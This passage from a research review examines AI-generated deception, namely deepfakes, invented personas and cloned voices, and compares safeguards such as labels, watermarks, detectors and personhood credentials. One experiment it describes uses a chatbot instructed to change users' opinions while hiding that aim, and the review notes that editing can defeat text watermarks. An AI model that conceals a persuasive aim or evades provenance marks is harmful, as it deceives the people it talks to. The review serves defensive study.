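The video still influenced people who believed the warning, so disbelief doesn't explain the remaining effect. In the smaller experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning thought the video was a deepfake, yet they rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, the same as the warned group as a whole. More than half of the 52 relied on the video to conclude that he was guilty. The general warning, by contrast, made people much less sure that Carter was guilty, but no more likely to think the video was a deepfake.

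In the remaining experiment, 223 British participants saw a deepfake video of Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessing to eating meat. The share who believed the confession because of the video fell from 87.5% without a warning to 56% with one.

Carter and Palmer are invented, which limits what the results show about impersonation. Some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film, where an official who confesses on camera is usually guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. Participants also knew nothing about either person beforehand that might have made the confession seem unlikely.

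Viewers do have that knowledge about real politicians, but it may not protect the politicians completely. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a two-country experiment in which viewers found altered videos far less believable than genuine articles, yet the politicians' reputations still suffered. Fact-checks may sometimes do better than labels, because a fact-check can deny an alleged scandal itself, while a deepfake label discredits only one recording of it. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos of a scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation, and a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced or eliminated the damage.

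An artificial witness can also harm someone who never appears on screen, as the invented student Oliver Taylor did in print. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then saw a deepfake in which a woman said she had recognised the driver as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. Some of them had first read a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely to be false. The warning made people less sure that Whittaker was guilty, but they were still more suspicious of him than people who never saw the video.

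In the second experiment, the researchers added a voiceover that introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction only about halved the video's effect, compared with the video that introduced him as a doctor and carried no warning. The researchers suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. Whittaker was the only suspect, so participants who dismissed the witness had nobody else to blame. The warning also said only that the content was "likely" to be false, so participants had some reason to remain a little suspicious of Whittaker.

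### Labels on messages, authors and portraits

Labels seem to do less to weaken an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written every message, but the researchers credited each one to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly 95% of the people who saw it believed it.

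The group told that a human expert wrote the message was in effect reading an invented author. Support in that group rose about one point more than in the group shown the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that merely claiming human authorship adds little to a well-argued message. But the "expert", unlike Hoskins, had no name, face or nationality. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had strong opinions, and they expect a larger penalty for AI messages that rely on a personal, human style.

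Other experiments have found that AI labels affect how people respond. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, cites one in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. But judging an argument unpersuasive is different from resisting it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured whether opinions changed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a labelled article on a representative sample of British adults and found that the label made the article seem less accurate but had limited wider effects.

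Readers may also take "AI-generated" to mean more than it does. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers doubt headlines with this label, even when they are true or written by humans, because they assume that AI did all the work. A journalist who used AI for a first draft and checked every fact could therefore lose as much trust from the label as a website with no human staff.

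Disclosing AI use can also make people trust the discloser less. Schilke and Reimann found this in 13 experiments, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026). Honest writers would therefore lose trust, while operators who hide their use of AI would avoid that loss unless somebody caught them.

For portraits, the effect of disclosure seems to depend partly on what else people think they are looking at. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, cite an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust only if participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. In another experiment they cite, people responded much less emotionally to a smile when they believed that AI had generated the photograph, but their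 response to angry faces didn't change.

Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people real and generated faces with the label "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or no label, while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Labels attracted attention, and an incorrect label seemed to make people reconsider the face. The signal the researchers used to measure emotional engagement did not change. They conclude that the faces gave viewers no reliable clue to their origin, but they had chosen generated faces that an earlier group consistently recognised as artificial. Brain signals and eye movements also don't show whether someone like Anna would lend money to the man in the picture.

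### Telling people that they are talking to AI

A notice has little effect if people already know what it tells them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card and a permanent banner with the EU's "AI-generated" label. A third saw the same label, a statement that "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

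The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the statement of its aim. Of the people who saw only the AI label, 97.8% remembered it. But in every group at least 98% knew they had talked to a chatbot, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. A label might have more effect in a social media feed, where people may not know who or what wrote a post.

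A disclosure that halves persuasion isn't necessarily an improvement. People who knew the chatbot's aim mentally argued against it more, but the experiment doesn't show that they got better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A health department that used a chatbot to explain a vaccine's benefits could also lose much of its influence if it disclosed that aim. Participants who knew the chatbot's aim also favoured heavier penalties for the campaign behind it.

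The evidence is mixed on whether people resist a chatbot simply because it is AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which persuasion was similar whether people thought they were talking to a human or to AI. However, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell more if they thought they were talking to a human.

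Attachment can also grow after disclosure. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 334 students at German universities spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers came from either real students or fictional students invented by a language model. Whatever the true source, the researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was AI.

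People who thought their partner was AI felt less close to them at the end, with an average rating of 3.72 against 4.17. But closeness rose in both groups, by 1.03 points with a supposed AI and 1.21 with a supposed human. By these figures, more than half of the final gap existed before the conversation began, so the notice seems mainly to have made people start out more distant. People also wrote answers about 8% shorter when they thought they were writing to AI.

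The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, so no partner could respond to what a participant said. They also excluded people with mental health difficulties, and each participant had just one conversation. The experiment therefore can't show how a lonely person would react to repeated reminders from a companion that remembers their earlier conversations.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argue that the repeated reminders in companion laws could harm isolated users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper. They point out that many users confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge or gossip, and that confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder might therefore not weaken the bond but make a lonely person feel lonelier.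 At worst, they fear, it could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality.

This warning is based on reasoning, not a trial. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and call for studies of when to send them and when to pause them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* suggests that legislators consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where the two researchers think a reminder may hurt most. A trial that randomly varied the timing of reminders could settle part of the disagreement, but it would need people on hand to support anyone in distress.

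### Effects on unlabelled and true content

Labelling some content also changes how people judge unlabelled content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) surveyed 1,354 people about claims illustrated with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as intended. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images.

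Labelling generated portraits could help a swindler who uses stolen photographs instead. If a dating site labelled every generated portrait, a profile for "James, an engineer" that used a stranger's holiday photographs would correctly have no label, and a cautious user might take that as a sign that James was real. Explaining the labels to users may not help much. Mitrevska and colleagues cite research on warnings about disputed content in which unmarked items gained credibility even after participants had learned how the labelling worked.

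An incorrect label can discredit a genuine recording. In Clark and Lewandowsky's larger experiment, the average guilt rating for the unaltered video was 2.18 without a warning and 1.29 when the researchers falsely called it a deepfake. In the experiment with Amelia Palmer, a false warning produced a smaller drop, which could have been due to chance. A politician caught on a real recording therefore has something to gain by calling it fake, as Mubarak Ardol did in Sudan.

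General warnings have a similar drawback, since the reminder that deepfakes exist also reduced belief in the unaltered confession. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings, which also may not help people find the fake. In an experiment that warned people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, only 21.6% picked only the fake, close to the 20% expected from choosing one video at random.

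### Which wording works best?

A label can describe how someone made the content, whether the person exists, whether the person said the words, or what the operator wants.

| Wording | What the audience learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Software made or altered the content | Whether the person exists and whether the claim is true |
| "This person does not exist" | The name and life story are invented | Who is behind the persona and whether the claim is true |
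| "This person did not say this" | The words are not the depicted person's | Whether other evidence supports the claim |
| "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | The operator's aim | Whether the chatbot's facts are correct |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that adding the chatbot's aim and instructions to an AI label made a large difference, although they can't tell which part of the addition mattered. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about how a post was made with labels about the harm it might do. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the harm labels were better suited to discouraging people from sharing them.

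The reason given for using AI may also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which people responded better to generated news images when the stated reason was privacy rather than saving money. The exiled journalist with a generated portrait could truthfully cite privacy, but Hoskins's operators could have falsely given the same reason.

None of these experiments compared "this person does not exist" with "this person did not say this". The two notices aren't interchangeable, because a notice that a real senator doesn't exist would be false, and a notice that Hoskins didn't say something would suggest that a real Hoskins had said something else. Telling readers that Hoskins did not exist would also have told them that his nationality was invented, which an AI label would not have done. It is unknown whether that would have changed their opinion of the war. A direct test could show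 the same column to similar groups of readers, each with a different accurate label, and measure their trust in the author separately from their agreement with the argument.

The same "AI-generated" label can be accurate on an invented journalist's portrait and on a politician's cloned voice. These experiments support using the label to tell people how content was made, but not relying on it to protect them from either kind of deception. They also can't show that it works better for one kind than the other, because the researchers used different questions and different participants to test confessions, policy arguments and friendly conversations. The statement of aim had the clearest effect on persuasion, but it depends on an operator who is willing or obliged to be honest, and Hoskins's operators had hidden even their country.

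## Which safeguards work against each kind of deception?

Operators who hide their own country won't label their personas, so someone else has to catch them, such as a platform, an editor, a relative or the company whose software they used. These people can compare an impersonator's face and voice with the real person's, and can usually phone that person. An invented persona such as Ervin Hoskins has no real person to check against, so safeguards against invented personas mostly rely on finding traces of whoever runs them.

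### Comparing a copy with the original

Companies that clone voices can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. The weakest proof is a tick box, which Consumer Reports found at four of these companies, because a user can easily tick it without the speaker's consent. In a stronger check, the user reads a newly chosen sentence aloud and the software compares that recording with the voice to be cloned. A match suggests that the speaker is present and cooperating. But people who have lost their speech to illness cannot pass this check, even if they want to rebuild their own voices from old recordings.

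A platform can also search for copies already uploaded. YouTube's likeness-detection tool lets users supply photographs of themselves, find deepfakes that show their face and request deletion, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Such tools typically turn a face into a list of numbers and flag videos with similar numbers. Loosening the match catches more altered copies but also flags more lookalikes. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) reports that YouTube opened its deepfake protections to all adults on 16 May 2026 and planned to add voices later in the year. Mark, whose holiday pictures became "Daniel", would have to give YouTube photographs of his face to find out whether anyone was using it there, and the tool would not check dating sites.

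Some providers refuse requests that involve particular people. In 2024 the voice company ElevenLabs began blocking clones of leading American and British election candidates. A blocklist can protect Joe Biden, but no company has a reason to include Deborah Del Mastro's daughter. The blocklist may also stop a teacher from making a clearly labelled history lesson about a president.

The simplest check on a suspicious call is to hang up and ring the person the caller claims to be, on a number already known to be theirs. This needs no new software, and it will work just as well if cloned voices become perfect. It fails if the real person doesn't answer, or if the caller frightens the victim out of trying. It is useless against an invented suitor, because the swindler will answer whenever the victim rings.

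Removal on request usually comes after the audience has seen the material, and it depends on the depicted person finding out. A telephone call or a private message leaves nothing on a public page to report. A politician may also report a genuine recording as fake, so a platform that removes everything on request will sometimes remove genuine recordings.

### Looking for the people behind an invented persona

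Each comment from an invented crowd may look ordinary, so platforms compare when accounts joined, which devices they share and how often they promote one another. If 20 supporters of a new road all joined in one week and always comment within minutes of each other, the platform has reason to investigate. But real campaigners can look much the same. For example, 40 members of a cycling club may receive the same email, join the site that evening and make the same argument.

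This method is weaker against a handful of journalists who write for different editors. Account-location information can help because it tests one claim in a biography, such as Hoskins's claim to be American. But a real American may be travelling, and location data can be wrong. Publishing the location of someone who writes under a pseudonym from a dictatorship may also endanger that writer.

Mina observes that newsrooms work hard to check facts but often assume that contributors are who they claim to be. An editor could ask for a video call, a referee who has met the writer, or payment details in a legal name. No single check would prove who the writer is, but anyone who invented seven journalists would have to find people to play them. When a column comes through another organisation, as Hoskins's did in Florida, the editor could ask whether anyone there had spoken to the author. A dissident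 can tell an editor her real name in confidence, but even that is too risky for some writers.

Advertiser verification identifies who is paying for an advertisement. Google asks advertisers to prove their identity, and Meta asks the same of political advertisers in the United States. These checks could help investigators trace the people who advertised a false dating service like Klub Romantis. They don't establish that the customer shown in an advertisement exists, and they don't apply to a column that an editor publishes for free. They also require small shops to hand over documents before they can advertise.

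Companies that make AI models can see the instructions that operators type, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic found many of the cases described earlier. Anthropic says that it disrupted the activity in each case it published, used the findings to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Okta, a company that sells login software, reports that Anthropic also announced in April 2026 that it would check the identity of the people behind some new accounts with a government identity document and a live selfie. Monitoring instructions can catch both invention and impersonation, but it only works when the operator uses that company's model, and honest customers lose some privacy.

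Reverse image search can expose Mark's stolen photographs but not a newly generated face, because it works by finding earlier copies. The search engine stores a compact numerical description of each picture on the web and looks for descriptions similar to the new picture's. Swindlers reuse pictures, so searching for a generated face could still reveal that "Daniel" appears on another site as "Stefan", but finding no match is not evidence that Daniel exists.

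### Marks inside the file

Provenance marking works the same way for invented and impersonated people, because it records how someone made the file. There are two main ways to mark pictures, sound and video.

With signed metadata, the generator attaches a record saying that AI made the file, then signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether either has changed. The best-known format is C2PA, which a group of technology and media companies developed. Because the record is separate from the content, it may disappear when a website converts the file. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes spread through the picture or sound itself. It survives more handling than metadata does, although cropping, resizing or conversion can damage it.

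Under the EU's code of practice, most content should therefore carry both. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary, practical way to meet duties under the AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), companies that sign it must also preserve existing marks and offer a detector, normally for free.

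Free-standing text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a single layer there. One common kind of text watermark secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each word and makes the model slightly favour one half. The detector counts how many words come from the favoured half. If g of n words do, the evidence is

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

where z is the number of standard deviations above what chance would produce. Suppose 60% of the words come from the favoured half. In a 200-word passage, z is 2.8, which would rarely happen by chance. In a 20-word comment it is only 0.9, which happens all the time. A watermark of this kind might therefore identify a newspaper column but not the short posts of an invented crowd.

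MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reports that editing can also typically disrupt a text watermark enough to avoid detection. At the time, ChatGPT's text had no watermark.

Platforms often miss the marks that identify AI-generated material, even when nobody has tampered with them. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had posted more than 200 images and videos, made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on five platforms that had promised to label such material.

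| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---:|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram (images) | 14% (15 of 105) |

All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit, in October 2025. Part of the problem was that companies put the mark in different places. Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's own generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, those three apparently weren't reading the field that Meta used. YouTube has since said that it will automatically label videos that make significant use of AI. Creators can dispute a label unless YouTube's own tools made the video or its C2PA record shows that AI generated all of it.

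Detectors have been just as uneven. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies that make generators. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, although California had required one from large providers since 2 August. Only one of the remaining detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator. Many providers still had until December to start marking their output under EU law, so a repeat test could give better results. For now, an editor checking a suspicious portrait may have to try several companies' detectors, because there is no common way to read watermarks. Signatories of the EU code have promised one by 2 February 2027.

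Other programs look for signs of AI in the content itself and don't need a mark. Their mistakes matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 columns, 20 of them machine-written, and its program catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 machine-written columns and 49 human ones, so people will have written nearly three-quarters of the columns it flags.

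Even a perfect detector would leave the question of identity open, since it would correctly pass a stolen photograph as genuine.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether a human is behind an account without asking which human. Someone joining an anonymous forum, for example, would show that they are a person without giving their name.

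1. Priya enrols with an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it has not given her a credential before, then puts one on her phone.
2. The forum asks for proof. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The phone also gives the forum a pseudonym that works only there. If Priya tries to open a second account, or returns after a ban, the forum sees the same pseudonym.
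4. At another site her phone produces a different pseudonym. The two sites and the issuer can't connect them through the credential, even if they compare records.

The forum learns that a person with a valid credential has joined and whether she has joined before, but not her name or what she looks like. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a company offering digital likenesses could not use the credential to check that customers were copying only themselves. One of Hoskins's operators could have held a valid credential and still written as Hoskins.

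Credentials do more against large crowds of fake accounts than against a few. Each issuer limits how many accounts a person can open, so if a site accepts three issuers and each allows one account, a person can have at most three. An operation with 1,000 accounts, like the Malaysian platform that Anthropic found, would need credentials from at least 334 people, while the operators of the seven false bylines would need them from three. Each account also needs its own credential. Biometric Update, an industry news site, reports that criminals sell verified cryptocurrency accounts for $200 to $400 each. At those prices, credentials for 1,000 accounts would cost $200,000 to $400,000, and credentials for the seven bylines would cost $1,400 to $2,800.

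People lend and sell proof of who they are. Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2019, verified its members through tests that everyone took at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that "puppeteers" soon controlled many members, at best paying them to keep proving that they were unique. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver and Nikulin, 2024) reports that 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022. The test had worked, because the members were real people, but they were no longer acting independently. Outside cryptocurrency, one in four gig workers had rented or sold access to a work account, according to a 2026 report by the credit agency TransUnion, cited by Biometric Update.

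Adler and colleagues suggest expiry dates and repeated checks as partial remedies, but these would not easily stop a willing lender who turns up for every check. Porcelli (2026) adds in *Clear Human Web* that a website can't tell a rented proof from one that a person has lent to their own AI assistant.

Other people may be unable to get a credential. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. If readers came to distrust every account without a credential, these people could still post, but perhaps nobody would believe them.

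### From the proposal to Zoom and Tinder

The largest working system of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company Sam Altman co-founded. Altman also runs OpenAI, so he has an interest in both software that can create false people and a product that detects them. The company's Orb, a spherical camera, photographs a person's eyes and face. It turns the irises into a code and checks that the person has not enrolled before, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. World says it has verified about 18 million people.

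Biometric Update reports that Tinder used World ID in Japan, partly to check ages, and extended support for it to the United States in 2026. Such a credential could limit how many profiles one swindler runs, but Anna could not use it to check whether the man behind Daniel's profile was called Daniel or looked like his pictures.

*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes Zoom's version, which became available to its business customers in October 2026. It goes further by comparing the face the Orb photographed, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears beside the participant. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, but employers can extend it to 30 days.

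The badge should catch a swindler using the face of Arup's finance chief, because the face on the call would not match the one he enrolled with. But the badge doesn't confirm a name. An impostor who used his own face and introduced himself as the finance chief could have a valid badge, and a new employee who had never met the real finance chief might believe him. To know who is on the call, a company still needs its own staff records.

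The selfie comparison for this service runs on the user's phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a separate draft design in which a sealed area of a cloud computer would process the raw face images and sign the result. Where the images are processed affects how much a user must trust the company. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete biometric data because it had used cryptocurrency to induce consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had already ordered World to stop scanning, calling the collection excessive. The Conversation also cites reports of speculators persuading people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their World IDs.

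Reddit takes a lighter approach, asking for proof of a human only when an account behaves suspiciously. It says it wants to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", as Biometric Update reports. The options it has considered include passkeys, which replace passwords with a key on the user's device, and outside companies that check biometrics or government documents. These checks would have hindered the Zurich researchers' automated accounts, but a human pretending to be a rape survivor would pass.

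European governments may eventually provide a broader system. EU countries must offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and Porcelli proposes using it to obtain anonymous tokens. An issuer would check the wallet once, then sign the tokens without seeing them, so it could not recognise them when the holder spent them on websites. People could still get more tokens than the limit allows, because current wallets don't restrict them to one pseudonym with the issuer. A government could also cut someone off by revoking the underlying identity data. Porcelli notes that a page backed by a person's token may still be machine-generated.

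### What the providers' own rules cover

Providers' rules on using a real person's likeness mostly depend on consent, while their rules on invented people depend on the persona's purpose. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They have no comparable ban on invented people, but they forbid fraud and deceptive influence campaigns, and OpenAI closed the accounts behind Hoskins. Anthropic's policy requires businesses that offer chatbots to the public to disclose that users are talking to AI, which the Chinese dating-app studio failed to do.

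Protections in AI video apps can change quickly. OpenAI's Sora 2 app let people create "cameos" of themselves and decide who could use them. Dead people could not make that choice, and OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made what it called "disrespectful depictions", according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI closed the app in April 2026 and planned to end developers' access in September, but closing it does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reports civil-society criticism that people harmed by the videos had no redress.

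Voice providers differ mainly in how they check consent. Consumer Reports found that Descript and Resemble AI did more to prevent unauthorised cloning than four companies that relied on a tick-box for consent, so stronger checks were already practical in 2025. Chatbot companies have relied heavily on removing characters after complaints. Character.AI said that the chatbot with Jennifer Crecente's name broke its rules on impersonation, but her father had to find it first. Meta told Reuters that it prohibited direct impersonation and allowed celebrity characters labelled as parody, but some of the characters Reuters found had no label.

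Outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate from these breaches because they can't see how many attempts the companies' filters stopped. Regular tests like Indicator's, in which someone tries the same requests on every service, would allow a fairer comparison.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check | The depicted person's participation | Unauthorised clones | Wholly invented people; services without the check | Excludes some people who can't record a new sample |
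| Face or voice matching | A reference sample | Copies on the platform that runs the search | Invented people; private calls | Handing over biometric data |
| Block on named people | A list of names or faces | Copies of famous people | Private individuals; invented people | Blocks some satire and education |
| Call-back | A number already known to be genuine | False relatives and executives | Invented suitors | A few minutes' delay |
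| Removal on request | A person who finds the copy and complains | Public deepfakes | Private messages; harm already done | Wrongful removal of genuine material |
| Detecting coordinated accounts | Data on many accounts | Invented crowds | A lone persona | Real campaigners may look coordinated |
| Editor's identity check | Time and a cooperative contributor | Invented journalists; false bylines | Writers on sites without editors | Risk to writers who need anonymity |
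| Account location | Reliable platform data | A false claim about country | False names with a true location | Loss of privacy, especially for exiles |
| Advertiser verification | Identity or company documents | Hidden buyers of advertisements | Unpaid posts and articles | Paperwork |
| Monitoring by model makers | Access to users' instructions | Both kinds, on that company's service | Other models; work done by hand | Less private conversations |
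| Reverse image search | An earlier copy on the public web | Stolen photographs | New generated faces | Almost none |
| Provenance marking | Surviving marks and a working detector | AI-made pictures, sound and some text | Unmarked files; stolen genuine photographs | Suspicion of honest AI users |
| Personhood credential | A trusted issuer and a limit per person | Large invented crowds | False names; lent or sold credentials | Excludes people who can't enrol |
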